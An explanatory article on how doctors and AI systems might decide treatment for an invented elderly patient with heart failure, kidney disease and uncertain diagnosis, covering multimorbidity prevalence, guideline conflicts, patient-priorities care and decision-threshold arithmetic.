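# Can AI systems make sound clinical decisions when the diagnosis is unclear and treatments conflict?

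## The decision a doctor faces when a patient has several conditions

Clinical decision-making means finding out what is wrong with a patient and choosing what to do about it. This is harder when the patient has several conditions, because the findings may fit more than one disease and a drug that helps one condition can make another worse. Clinical guidelines, the published recommendations that doctors follow, usually deal with one condition each, so they give limited help with the combination. Some doctors and patients now ask artificial intelligence (AI) systems about such cases. Judging the advice requires some idea of what makes a decision good and how a doctor reaches one.

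### How many patients have several conditions

Multimorbidity means having two or more long-term conditions. *Epidemiology of multimorbidity and implications for health care, research, and medical education* (Barnett et al., 2012) reports that 23.2% of 1,751,841 people in Scotland had at least two of 40 conditions in their records as of March 2007. Most people aged 65 and over had multimorbidity, but people under 65 made up slightly more than half of all those affected because they far outnumber older people. Multimorbidity began 10 to 15 years earlier in the most deprived areas than in the most affluent.

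A recent American figure is more than twice as high. *Trends in Multiple Chronic Conditions Among US Adults, By Life Stage* (Watson, Wiltz and colleagues, 2025) reports that 51.4% of US adults, and 78.8% of those aged 65 and over, had two or more of 12 conditions in 2023. Most of the gap probably comes from how people were counted. The American survey leaves out children, relies largely on what people remember a doctor telling them, and includes obesity and high cholesterol, which are very common. The figure from the same survey was 47.3% in 2013, so it rose by only about four points in a decade.

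The estimate also depends on how many conditions a study counts. *The impact of varying the number and selection of conditions* (MacRae and colleagues, 2023) counted 80 and found that 40.5% of people of all ages, and 84.4% of those in their seventies, had at least two. Published studies have counted anywhere from 2 to 285 conditions, according to *Variation in multimorbidity estimates due to clinical coding* (Isaac, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). *About half of older adults have two or more chronic conditions* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the worldwide share among older adults at 46%, but 26 of its 49 studies come from China and the results vary enormously. No single estimate is very reliable, but on the British and American counts, a woman in her late seventies would usually have at least two long-term conditions.

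### A 78-year-old woman, breathless

The example patient in the rest of this section is invented but not unusual. She is 78 and has heart failure, meaning her heart no longer pumps well enough and fluid tends to build up in her lungs and legs. She also has chronic kidney disease, painful osteoarthritis in her knees, and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form and can cause a stroke. To prevent one, she takes an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting. Today she arrives at the emergency department breathless and with low blood pressure.

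A sudden worsening of her heart failure would explain this, and so would an infection, most likely pneumonia. She may also have both, since an infection can cause a weak heart to fail. This is diagnostic ambiguity, which means that the findings could come from different diagnoses or from several at once.

Her situation is common among old people who cannot breathe properly. *Acute respiratory failure in the elderly* (Ray et al., 2006) covers 514 patients aged 65 or over who came to an emergency department in respiratory failure. An expert panel later determined the causes from the completed charts, finding fluid on the lungs from a failing heart in 43% of patients and pneumonia in 35%. The paper reports "more than two diagnoses" in 47% of patients, but this probably means "two or more", because the shares it lists for the five main causes add up to only 131%.

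Other counts of mixed causes are much lower. A narrative review, *Pulmonary Embolism and Respiratory Deterioration in Chronic Cardiopulmonary Disease*, cites a large cohort of breathless emergency patients in which physicians attributed fewer than 10% of cases to the heart and lungs together. That cohort was not limited to old people in respiratory failure, and the figure reflects the physicians' own judgments, whereas Ray's panel had the whole chart. The 78-year-old is much more like the patients in Ray's study.

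Mistakes with such patients are common and may be deadly. In the same study, emergency doctors missed a diagnosis in 20% of patients and gave inappropriate treatment to 32%. Of the patients who received inappropriate treatment, 25% died in hospital, compared with 11% of the rest. Some of that difference may be because the sickest patients are also the hardest to diagnose, so the figures do not show how many deaths better decisions would have prevented.

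### From findings to a plan, and back

The doctor first asks how quickly the breathlessness came on and whether the woman has had a cough or fever, gained weight or missed any tablets. The doctor then examines her and orders blood tests and a chest X-ray. Her existing conditions make much of this information hard to interpret. Crackling sounds in the lungs fit both explanations, an old person with pneumonia may have no fever, and a common blood marker of heart failure is also high in kidney disease and atrial fibrillation.

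The doctor uses the findings to form a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain them. The doctor can act before narrowing the list to one condition. According to the National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a working diagnosis can be such a list, which clinicians refine as information comes in and share with the patient along with their uncertainty. A careful doctor has at least a rough sense of how likely each condition is. These estimates are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the conditions turn out to be present. If a doctor or a program gives pneumonia a 70% chance in each of a hundred patients, about seventy of them should turn out to have it.

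The doctor must next make the management decision, which is whether to test, treat, stop a treatment, wait or refer now. *Lung and cardiac ultrasound for respiratory distress in the elderly* (2025), a clinical trial protocol, lists the usual emergency treatments: antibiotics for bacterial pneumonia, and furosemide with nitrates for acute heart failure. Furosemide makes the kidneys pass more fluid, which may clear this woman's lungs but worsen her kidney function. Nitrates widen the blood vessels, which lowers blood pressure, and hers is already low. This is a treatment conflict, a case in which the recommended treatment for one condition worsens another condition or clashes with another treatment.

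Then the doctor watches what happens and revises the diagnosis or the plan. If her breathing eases within hours of a dose of furosemide, heart failure becomes a more likely explanation, though pneumonia remains possible. If her blood pressure drops further, the plan has to change whatever the diagnosis. A treatment is therefore also a test, and the doctor may repeat the steps several times in one night.

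Doctors sometimes start treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. *Diagnostic Uncertainty in Dyspneic Patients with Cancer in the Emergency Department* (2021) gives comparison figures for breathless older emergency patients in general. Doctors treated about 15% of them for more than one cause but recorded more than one diagnosis in only about 6%. Poor record-keeping may explain part of that gap, but part of it probably comes from doctors treating several possible causes before the test results are back. A doctor might reasonably do this for the 78-year-old by starting antibiotics and treating the heart as well.

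### Why choosing an action differs from naming a disease

Research on how doctors think has mostly studied diagnosis. In *Management Reasoning*, Cook, Durning and colleagues (2019) contrast diagnosis with what they call management reasoning, the thinking behind decisions on treatment, further tests, follow-up and the use of limited resources. They describe diagnosis as mainly classification. Given enough information, a diagnosis is usually right or wrong, and the patient's wishes should not influence it. Management usually has several reasonable answers, and the choice among them depends on preferences and practical constraints. The doctor has to negotiate the plan with the patient, and it changes over time.

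In CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems* (2026), Andrew Parsons, a physician at the University of Virginia, describes two 68-year-old men who have the same slow-growing prostate cancer but for whom different decisions are sound. Each can have surgery or radiation now, at the risk of incontinence and changes to sexual function, or have regular tests and treat the tumour only if it grows. In a study of more than 82,000 men with early prostate cancer, fewer than 3 in 100 died of it within 15 years, whether they were treated or monitored, though the cancer was about twice as likely to spread under monitoring. One man is otherwise healthy and cannot bear to live with an untreated cancer, so he chooses treatment. Monitoring is better for the other because he has advanced heart failure, which threatens him sooner than the tumour does.

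Sometimes a practical obstacle rules out the treatment that guidelines recommend. *Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task* (2009) describes a woman with poorly controlled diabetes for whom all the medical evidence supports several insulin injections a day. She lives alone, and her arthritis is too severe for her to inject herself.

The same considerations apply to the 78-year-old once her emergency is under control. She might most want to walk to the shops without pain, and accept some extra risk to do so. Or she might care more about staying off dialysis or never spending another week in hospital. Each priority could lead a competent doctor to a different plan for her knees, heart drugs and follow-up. But some plans are wrong whatever her priorities, such as sending her home untreated tonight because the diagnosis is uncertain.

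Diagnosis and management overlap more than this account suggests. The patient's wishes affect how thoroughly to look for a disease, though not which disease she has. *Identifying opportunities for shared decision-making through patients' and physicians' perceptions* (2025), an analysis of malpractice claims in general practice, found such choices throughout the diagnostic process: whether and when to test, and how much remaining uncertainty to accept. Ordering a scan is also a management decision, and a patient may reasonably decline the scan.

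There is also little direct evidence on how doctors manage patients. Cook, Stephenson and colleagues (2022), in *Management reasoning scripts*, proposed that experienced doctors have ready-made sequences of steps, which they fill in with each patient's details. The idea is plausible, but it is based on ten videos of simulated visits, each at most seven minutes long and built around one main problem, such as high blood pressure. Cook, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) used the same videos in *Management Reasoning: Empirical Determination of Key Features and a Conceptual Model* to claim that this reasoning takes place between people and not only in the clinician's head. Neither paper shows how a good doctor handles a patient with four conditions and an uncertain diagnosis. Researchers know little about expert practice, which limits any comparison between it and software.

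### Three kinds of system

A rule-based system follows rules that people have written, each of which specifies an action for a given situation. One rule might recommend an anticoagulant for anyone over 75 with atrial fibrillation. Another might trigger a warning when a doctor orders an anti-inflammatory painkiller for a patient who already takes an anticoagulant. Both would apply to the 78-year-old, and her doctor could trace each piece of advice to the rule that produced it. But it is hard to write rules that cover every case, because the 40 conditions on the Scottish list form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Somebody has to work out which of these combinations need their own rule, even though most don't.

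A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data, so no one has to write its rules. *A novel interpretable deep learning model for diagnosis* (2024), for example, set out to diagnose breathless emergency patients with a model trained on the records of an entire health care system. A policy learned from records goes further and maps a patient's state (her blood pressure, kidney function and current drugs) to an action, such as a dose. Training usually scores what happened to past patients, by survival for instance, and searches for the actions that would have raised the score. But the records show only what followed the treatment each doctor chose, and they may omit the doctor's reasons for choosing it.

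A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Someone can give it the woman's full story in ordinary words, including what she wants, and get back a differential diagnosis, a plan and a list of reasons, even if nobody foresaw her combination of conditions. LLMs already do well on diagnosis alone. Parsons cites an April 2026 study in which OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, reached 78% accuracy on complex published cases. He doubts that this carries over to management, because a model lacks information about what a patient has been through and which risks she would accept. That objection is fair for a chatbot given only a two-line question, but weaker for a system that can read her record and ask her questions. The emergency doctor on duty may never have met her either.

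Testing whether any of these kinds of system can make sound decisions for such a patient requires a reference standard, an answer or set of acceptable answers to compare each decision with. For a diagnosis, a panel can often supply one later from the completed chart, as in Ray's study. But no chart records what would have happened to the 78-year-old on the treatment she did not get. A system could fail her by an error of omission, leaving out an action she needed, or by an error of commission, recommending one that harms her. It could also defer, passing her case to a clinician. Deferral is sometimes the right choice, but it can also be a way of avoiding a decision she needs within the hour.

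## How treatments for different conditions come to conflict

Suppose the 78-year-old has been buying ibuprofen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, for her knees. It lets her walk to the shops, but it also makes her kidneys hold on to salt and water, which strains a weak heart, and it can damage kidneys that already work poorly. It can also make the stomach bleed, which could be serious because she takes an anticoagulant. The ibuprofen may have helped cause the breathlessness that brought her to the emergency department.

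### Five kinds of conflict

The danger ibuprofen poses to her heart and kidneys is a conflict between a drug and another condition, and it would exist even if she took no other drugs. The added bleeding risk is mostly a conflict between two drugs, ibuprofen and the anticoagulant. Ibuprofen also makes diuretics less effective, including the furosemide she may need tonight. Software can check for both kinds of conflict, but only if someone has recorded the ibuprofen, which people often buy without a prescription.

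Goals can conflict too. She wants to walk without pain and stay off dialysis, and ibuprofen helps with the first at some risk to the second. With more data on the drug, she would know how large the risk is, but she would still have to decide whether the pain relief justifies it. Advice can conflict even when no drug is involved, as it can for a woman with both osteoporosis and advanced nerve damage from diabetes. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005) examined an osteoporosis guideline that recommends weight-bearing exercise to strengthen bones and a diabetes guideline that warns that some patients with advanced nerve damage should avoid it.

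Some treatments conflict only in their timing. A patient should take alendronate, a weekly tablet for osteoporosis, on an empty stomach. Calcium, which the same patient usually needs, can lower the amount of alendronate in her blood. She can have both if she takes them at different times.

Even treatments that do not interact can be too much in total. Treatment burden is the work and inconvenience that care imposes on a patient. Older adults with at least three chronic conditions spend an average of two hours a day on healthcare tasks, plus half a day for each healthcare visit, according to figures cited in *Guiding Post-Hospital Recovery by ‘What Matters’*. This burden can lead patients to decline treatment. *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions* (Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues, 2015) describes a 63-year-old woman who was taking aspirin and clopidogrel after a heart attack, both of which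 make bleeding more likely. Her doctor offered her a drug to protect her stomach, but she declined it because she was still getting used to taking five drugs for her heart.

### Following every guideline at once

Boyd and colleagues worked out what would happen if a doctor followed all the relevant guidelines for one patient. Their hypothetical patient was a 79-year-old woman with high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoporosis, osteoarthritis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung disease that narrows the airways), all of moderate severity. They combined the recommendations from the current guideline for each condition. Where they had a choice, they picked generic drugs with the fewest daily doses and the least potential for side effects.

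The woman still ended up with 12 drugs, taken in 19 doses at five times of day and costing $406 a month. She also had 14 non-drug activities. The plan included naproxen, an anti-inflammatory, which could raise her blood pressure and, together with her daily aspirin, cause bleeding. Boyd and colleagues also read guidelines for four other common diseases. Of the nine guidelines, only four addressed older people with several conditions, and none discussed the burden of the whole treatment plan on patients or their families.

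A single invented patient cannot show how common such conflicts are, and researchers can easily give her conditions whose treatments clash. Dumbreck and colleagues therefore counted conflicts systematically. They took 12 guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service in England. A general practitioner and two pharmacists listed every drug that the guidelines for type 2 diabetes, depression and heart failure recommended for long-term use. They looked up each drug in the *British National Formulary*, the standard British reference on medicines, and recorded warnings about the other 11 conditions and potentially serious interactions with drugs from any of the 12 guidelines.

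| Guideline | Conflicts between a drug and another condition | Of these, with chronic kidney disease | Conflicts between two drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 32 | 27 | 133 |
| Depression | 6 | 6 | 89 |
| Heart failure | 10 | 10 | 111 |

The guidelines mentioned very few of these. The heart failure guideline discussed none of its 111 drug pairs, and the diabetes guideline discussed two of its 133. These omissions matter for the 78-year-old because 23% of people with heart failure also have chronic kidney disease, which is involved in nearly all the conflicts between a drug and a disease.

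The kidney figures overstate the problem because, for kidney disease alone, the panel also counted warnings that call for a different dose. These make up 22 of the 43 kidney conflicts in the table, and a doctor can often deal with them by prescribing less. "Potentially serious" describes how severe a harm would be if it happened, and many of these harms are rare. But the study looked for conflicts between drugs and diseases only among the drugs for diabetes, depression and heart failure, so it would not have counted ibuprofen's effect on heart failure as such a conflict. It also left out drugs for short-term illness, such as antibiotics. The guidelines date from 2006 to 2011, so the exact counts are out of date.

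The number of treatment conflicts depends heavily on what counts as one. Dumbreck and colleagues cite an American survey in which a fifth of older adults were taking a drug for one condition that could worsen another. The survey counted the use of beta blockers, which slow the heart, in people with both heart disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. These drugs carry some risk for the lungs, but for most such patients the benefit is greater. A program that flagged every conflict of this sort would often warn doctors about good treatment.

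### Why the evidence is thin

Knowing that two treatments conflict is much easier than knowing which one to give up. The best evidence would come from trials in patients with both conditions, but trials often exclude them. Boyd and colleagues note that the trials behind the atrial fibrillation guideline left out people at high risk of bleeding and that their participants were younger than the average patient. The 78-year-old might not have qualified for the trials that justify her anticoagulant. Trials also measure benefits better than harms, particularly harms to people older and frailer than the participants.

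Including patients with several conditions in trials would help, but it would not be enough, because conditions and drugs form too many combinations to test. Ten drugs alone make 45 pairs. Many combinations are also uncommon. Only 1.4% of people with type 2 diabetes also have rheumatoid arthritis, so a diabetes trial of 5,000 typical patients would include about 70 people with both conditions. Even fewer would be taking any particular arthritis drug, and a trial could not detect a moderate difference in a group that small.

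Doctors therefore have to extrapolate. They know roughly what a drug does for people with one disease and something about how it affects the kidneys, and they combine the two. This is often reasonable, but two careful doctors can extrapolate differently, with no trial to show which of them is right.

### How a shorter life reduces the benefit

Many drugs prevent future illness but don't make the patient feel better today. Suppose a drug prevents one stroke for every 50 patients who take it, but only after five years. If 40% of patients like the 78-year-old live that long, the share who benefit is 0.4 × 1/50, or one in 125.

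A treatment's harms often come sooner than its benefits. For example, a drug that prevents strokes might cause a serious bleed in one patient in 100 during the first few months. Among 1,000 patients who all live five years, it prevents 20 strokes and causes 10 bleeds. If only 400 of them live that long, it prevents 8 strokes and still causes about 10 bleeds. The drug might still be worth taking, since a stroke is usually worse than a bleed, but the case for it is much weaker.

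The benefit of a real drug usually builds gradually instead of starting suddenly after five years. Boyd and colleagues point out that other diseases can also increase a treatment's benefit, and a patient at high risk of a stroke has more to gain from preventing one. The 78-year-old may therefore have good reason to keep taking her anticoagulant even if she has only two or three years to live, but a drug that slowly reduces a distant risk is harder to justify.

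According to NICE's *Multimorbidity assessment, prioritisation, and management of care* (2016), preventive drugs become harder to justify as life expectancy falls, and each additional drug may help less than the one before. But of the nine guidelines that Boyd and colleagues read, only the one for diabetes compared the time a treatment takes to work with the patient's life expectancy.

### How doctors settle a conflict

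Under NICE's guideline *Multimorbidity* (NG56, 2016), the doctor asks how the patient's illnesses and treatments affect her daily life, and then what matters most to her, such as independence, avoiding a stroke, taking fewer drugs or living longer. The doctor then reviews each treatment with her answers in mind, and the two agree on a plan. NICE recommends this approach for anyone who takes 15 or more regular medicines, and suggests considering it for those who take 10 to 14. It also warns that guidance on single conditions regularly relies on evidence from people without multimorbidity.

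Doctors have to assess drugs for symptoms and drugs for prevention differently. The doctor can ask the 78-year-old whether ibuprofen helps her knees. If she isn't sure, she can stop taking it for a while, then review the result with the doctor and restart it if necessary. Her risks are high enough that most doctors would advise her to stop anyway and would look for another way to treat the pain. She cannot feel whether a preventive drug is working, so the doctor has to estimate its benefit from trials and her life expectancy. The evidence sometimes favours stopping. For patients who have taken a bisphosphonate, the class of bone drugs that includes alendronate, for three years, NICE finds no consistent evidence that three more years bring further benefit or that stopping does harm.

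Dumbreck and colleagues work through a case much like hers. A 72-year-old man with heart failure, atrial fibrillation and chronic kidney disease has just learned that he also has type 2 diabetes. His heart failure rules out the diabetes drug pioglitazone. Another option, a sulphonylurea, would interact with his anticoagulant, warfarin. Metformin is possible, but his kidney function is low enough that the doctor must review the dose and might have to stop the drug if his kidney function falls further. He chooses metformin with close monitoring. The doctor also stops amlodipine, a blood pressure drug that may be making his ankles swell and that interacts with his statin. His blood pressure might then rise enough to allow more ramipril, which would help his heart and kidneys.

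No single-disease guideline would have produced that plan. The doctor found it by looking at all the drugs together and asking which one the patient could do without. NG56 encourages this, but it gives no formula for comparing a painful knee with a small added risk of dialysis. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Framework for Multimorbidity* that there is no uniform standard for applying several guidelines to one patient. They aimed to write one by June 2026, and their first draft was a 12-step decision graph.

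Patient priorities care, an approach developed by the American geriatrician Mary Tinetti and others, bases treatment decisions on what the patient wants. A trained member of the clinic's staff helps her name a specific, realistic goal, such as walking to the shops twice a week. Her record lists this goal, the treatments she finds helpful, those she finds too bothersome, and the problem she most wants her doctors to work on. Her doctors then start, stop or continue treatments one at a time and judge each by whether it brings her closer to the goal. If they disagree, they use her priorities to choose between their recommendations.

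### Whether these approaches improve outcomes

The trial evidence is modest. *Association of Patient Priorities–Aligned Decision-Making With Patient Outcomes* (Tinetti, Naik and colleagues, 2019) compared patients who received priorities care with patients who received usual care. According to the John A. Hartford Foundation's summary of the paper, treatment burden fell more in the priorities group, and doctors stopped more of those patients' medicines. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and stopping a medicine is not a benefit in itself.

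*Patient Priorities–Aligned Care for Older Adults With Multiple Conditions* (Tinetti, Hashmi and colleagues, 2024), a second trial that was also not randomised, compared 129 patients at one Cleveland Clinic practice with 135 at another. They were 75 years old on average, with about six chronic conditions and eight prescription drugs each. After nine months, treatment burden averaged 12.7 points with priorities care and 17.9 with usual care, on a scale from 0 to 150. If the approach had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time (P = 0.07), and researchers usually require less than 5%. Patients in the priorities group also spent 4.6 fewer days in hospital or otherwise away from home for health reasons over a year (days after a death counted too), but this difference was even more compatible with chance (P = 0.27). Ability to take part in social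 activities was about the same in both groups.

These results are weak evidence for or against a benefit. The researchers cut their enrolment target from 500 to 250 because of the pandemic, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Both groups also began with burden scores of about 12 out of 150, which left little room for improvement. The gap between the groups opened mainly because scores rose in the usual-care group.

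Other attempts to improve care for these patients have done no better. Tinetti and colleagues cite three systematic reviews of shared goal-setting and decision-making, which found no difference in quality of life or health care use. In some of the studies, though, patients were more likely to see their care as related to their goals. Fortin, Stewart and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Challenges in Multimorbidity Research* that randomised trials have not shown that primary care interventions improve outcomes for people with multimorbidity. Six trials published from 2019 onwards had mixed results.

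One possible explanation is that averaging hides the benefit. If one patient gives up a drug to feel less dizzy and another accepts an extra drug to avoid a stroke, both may get what they wanted without any change in the group's average quality of life. This is plausible, but people could use the same explanation to defend an approach that does not work, so supporters need to show that patients more often reach the goals they set.

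Better evidence may come from a randomised trial. *Effect of Patient Priorities Care Implementation in Older Veterans*, a registry entry from the VA Office of Research and Development, describes a completed trial of priorities care in 420 veterans aged 65 or over. Random assignment removes the main weakness of the earlier studies. But the same doctors could treat patients in both groups, and what they learned from the priorities group may have changed how they treated the other group. That would make any real benefit look smaller than it is.

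## Choosing a treatment before the diagnosis is certain

The 78-year-old's doctor can review her painkillers and preventive drugs over several weeks, but her breathlessness and low blood pressure need a decision tonight, before anyone knows whether the cause is her heart, an infection or both. One method for such choices is decision analysis, in which the doctor assigns a probability to each possible cause and a value to each outcome, then picks the action with the best average result. Schwartz, Gorry and colleagues (1973) recommended it for complex cases in *Decision analysis and clinical judgment*, arguing that medical schools taught plenty of facts but little about how to combine them. The figures below for the 78-year-old are illustrative.

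### Updating the probabilities

Suppose the doctor has examined her and puts the chance of a heart failure flare alone at 45%, infection alone at 30%, both at 20% and neither at 5%. Assume that an ultrasound scan shows fluid in the lungs of 90% of such patients with a flare alone, 80% of those with both conditions and 10% of the rest.

To update the probabilities with Bayes' rule, the doctor multiplies the probability of each state by how often that state produces the finding, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Among 1,000 women like her, 450 have heart failure alone, and the scan shows fluid in 405 of them. It also shows fluid in 160 women with both conditions, 30 with infection alone and 5 with neither. Of the 600 women whose scans show fluid, 405, or 67.5%, have heart failure alone.

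| What she has | Before the scan | If the scan shows fluid | If it shows none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure alone | 45% | 67.5% | 11.25% |
| Infection alone | 30% | 5% | 67.5% |
| Both | 20% | 26.7% | 10% |
| Neither | 5% | 0.8% | 11.25% |

Fluid on the scan makes infection alone very unlikely, but she still has about a 32% chance of infection, most likely together with heart failure.

The doctor can repeat the process with the next finding, starting from the new probabilities. But crackling sounds in the lungs and fluid on the scan may be two signs of the same fluid. A doctor or program that counts them as separate evidence will overestimate the probability of heart failure.

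### The treatment threshold

With one possible disease, one treatment and no more tests to do, the doctor only has to decide how likely the disease must be before treating it. The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked this out in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the derivation. Let p be the probability of disease. B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p, so it is better than no treatment when

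p × B > (1 − p) × H

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (B + H) > H, so the doctor should treat when

p > H / (H + B)

If the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm, the threshold for treating is a 10% probability of disease. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable because it can kill quickly, with lung cancer, where they want to be nearly certain before they start chemotherapy.

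In *Clinical decision theory*, Habbema (1995) considers a patient who may have a deep vein clot. Without treatment, 10% of patients with a clot soon die of it. With an anticoagulant, 2% die, from either the clot or bleeding. The drug also kills 1% of patients who have no clot. The benefit of treating a patient with a clot (B) is therefore 8 percentage points, and the harm of treating a patient without one (H) is 1 point, so the threshold is 1/9, or about 11%. The doctor should treat when the probability of a clot is above that threshold, which means treating many patients who probably have no clot.

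These figures count only deaths, and the doctor may not know them exactly. If the benefit is between 5 and 15 times the harm, the threshold is between about 6% and 17%. A patient with a 40% chance of a clot is above that whole range and should get the drug. Checking whether a decision stays the same when the numbers change is called sensitivity analysis. The estimate of benefit must also allow for the risk that treatment fails, which *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic* (2017) adds to the model. If the anticoagulant had half the benefit Habbema assumes, the threshold would rise from 11% to 20%.

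### When a test is worth doing

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added tests to the model, giving two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

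Habbema's test is venography, an X-ray of the veins with injected dye. He assumes that it is always right but kills 0.2% of patients. Compared with doing nothing, testing lets the doctor find and treat clots, which saves 8% of the patients who have one. This benefit outweighs the test's risk if 8% × p is more than 0.2%, where p is the probability of a clot, so p must be above 2.5%. Compared with treating everyone, testing spares patients without a clot a 1% risk of fatal bleeding. This outweighs the test's risk if 1% × (1 − p) is more than 0.2%, so p must be below 80%. The patient with a 40% chance of a clot should therefore have the test first, although the doctor would be right to treat if no test were available.

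Most tests make mistakes, which narrows this range. Let T be the harm of the test itself, Se its sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it detects) and Sp its specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it clears). Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, give expected values for testing, treating and doing nothing. Without the terms they add for intuition, these lead to

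testing threshold = [(1 − Sp) × H + T] / [(1 − Sp) × H + Se × B]

test-treatment threshold = [Sp × H − T] / [Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B]

If a test had the same risk as venography but a sensitivity and specificity of only 90%, then with Habbema's figures for the drug, it would be worth doing when the probability of a clot is between about 4% and 41%. Above 41%, the test would miss too many clots, and the doctor should treat without testing.

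### Four possibilities instead of two

Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi point out in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* that the 1975 model assumes the patient has one illness or none. The 78-year-old may have both heart failure and an infection. If she has only heart failure, a diuretic such as furosemide would help clear her lungs. If she has only an infection, intravenous fluids may raise her blood pressure. But a diuretic could lower her blood pressure further, and fluids could build up in her lungs if her heart is failing.

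The table below compares each treatment with waiting, so waiting scores 0 in every row. Waiting means giving her oxygen and watching her closely, but giving neither treatment yet. Antibiotics don't conflict with either treatment, so we assume she gets them in every case.

| What she has | Probability | Diuretic | Fluids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure alone | 0.45 | +8 | −8 |
| Infection alone | 0.30 | −10 | +10 |
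| Both | 0.20 | −6 | +1 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −2 | 0 |

Multiplying each value by its probability and adding up gives

diuretic: (0.45 × 8) − (0.30 × 10) − (0.20 × 6) − (0.05 × 2) = −0.7

fluids: −(0.45 × 8) + (0.30 × 10) + (0.20 × 1) + (0.05 × 0) = −0.4

Both treatments are worse than waiting, so the doctor should hold off and test.

A doctor who assumed that the patient had exactly one of the two illnesses would choose differently. Without the rows for "both" and "neither", the probabilities become 0.6 for heart failure and 0.4 for infection. The diuretic then scores (0.6 × 8) − (0.4 × 10) = +0.8 and appears to be best. A language model that pursued a single diagnosis could make the same mistake.

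The total probability of heart failure is also misleading. Hers is 65%, counting the cases with an infection and those without. Using the values for each illness alone, the threshold for the diuretic is 10 / (10 + 8), or 56%, so a doctor following the simple rule would give it. The formula still works if B and H are averages over everything else she might have. The diuretic's average benefit to women like her with heart failure is only 3.7, because some of them also have an infection, and its average harm to those without heart failure is 8.9. The threshold is then 71%, so her 65% chance is too low to justify the diuretic.

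This corrected threshold applies only to her mix of probabilities. *DECIDE-Lab* (Allenbrand, 2026), a framework for choosing laboratory tests, therefore replaces the single threshold with regions when there are several possible diagnoses. Each region contains all the combinations of probabilities for which a given action is best.

### What tests, small doses and waiting are worth

If a perfect test could identify her condition at once, she would get the diuretic for heart failure alone, fluids for infection with or without heart failure, and no treatment if she had neither. The average result would be (0.45 × 8) + (0.30 × 10) + (0.20 × 1) + (0.05 × 0) = 6.8. The best choice without a test scores 0, so perfect information is worth 6.8, and no test can be worth more to this decision. The two treatments differ by only 0.3, so identifying her condition matters far more than choosing the better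 treatment now.

The ultrasound scan described earlier provides much of that value. If it shows fluid, which happens in 60% of cases, the diuretic is the best choice, scoring 3.28 on average. If it shows no fluid, giving fluids scores 5.95. The scan is worth (0.6 × 3.28) + (0.4 × 5.95), or about 4.35, before subtracting its cost and any delay. Some danger remains, because 27% of the women whose scans show fluid have both conditions, and the diuretic would harm them.

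Allenbrand shows that, under standard decision theory, a test has value only if at least one of its possible results would change what the doctor does. Allenbrand works for Quest Diagnostics, which sells laboratory tests, but the rule is a reason to order fewer tests.

Speed matters as well as accuracy. Suppose each hour of delay reduces the remaining benefit of the right treatment by 10%. A perfect test that took six hours would then be worth 6.8 × 0.9⁶, or about 3.6, while the less accurate scan would be worth about 3.9 if it took one hour.

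Waiting can be dangerous for patients this ill. In *Acute respiratory failure in the elderly*, the expert panel judged treatment inappropriate if a patient with heart failure left the emergency room without receiving a diuretic or a nitrate. Patients with two causes of respiratory failure needed treatment for both. Patients treated inappropriately had nearly three times the odds of death, after the researchers adjusted for other risk factors. That is a good reason to test quickly, but it does not show that the 78-year-old should have a diuretic before anyone knows why her blood pressure is low.

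A small dose can be a compromise. Suppose a quarter of the usual dose of diuretic has a quarter of the benefits and harms. Its immediate effect would score about −0.2, slightly worse than waiting. But if her response over the next hour were even half as informative as the scan, the information would be worth about 2. A treatment that is slightly harmful on average can therefore be worth trying, provided the harm is small and the doctor can stop in time. Her response might be hard to interpret, though, because the oxygen could also improve her breathing.

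Reversible steps have an advantage for the same reason. The doctor can stop an infusion if the patient gets worse, but can't undo an operation. If the two had the same average result given what is known now, the infusion would be the better choice because the doctor could still act on new information.

### The numbers doctors rarely have

The method requires the probability of each combination of conditions, but studies usually report each condition separately. In *Acute respiratory failure in the elderly*, 43% of patients had heart failure and 35% had pneumonia, so 15% would have both if the two were independent. The panel named pneumonia as a cause of the heart failure in 38 patients (7%), but this count leaves out anyone who had both without one causing the other.

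There is also little reason to expect the conditions to be independent. An infection can trigger heart failure, which makes the two occur together more often. But every patient in the study was breathless, and once one condition explains the breathlessness, there is less reason to suspect the other. With ten possible conditions, there would be 1,024 combinations to estimate.

The effects of treatment in patients with several conditions are even harder to find. Without a trial in patients with both heart failure and infection, a doctor might estimate the diuretic's effect by adding its effects in each condition alone. In the example, adding +8 and −10 gives −2. Using −2 instead of −6 raises the diuretic's total score from −0.7 to +0.1, slightly above the score for waiting. The decision therefore depends on whether the diuretic's effect in patients with both conditions is worse than the sum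 of its separate effects, which can't be determined from evidence on each condition alone.

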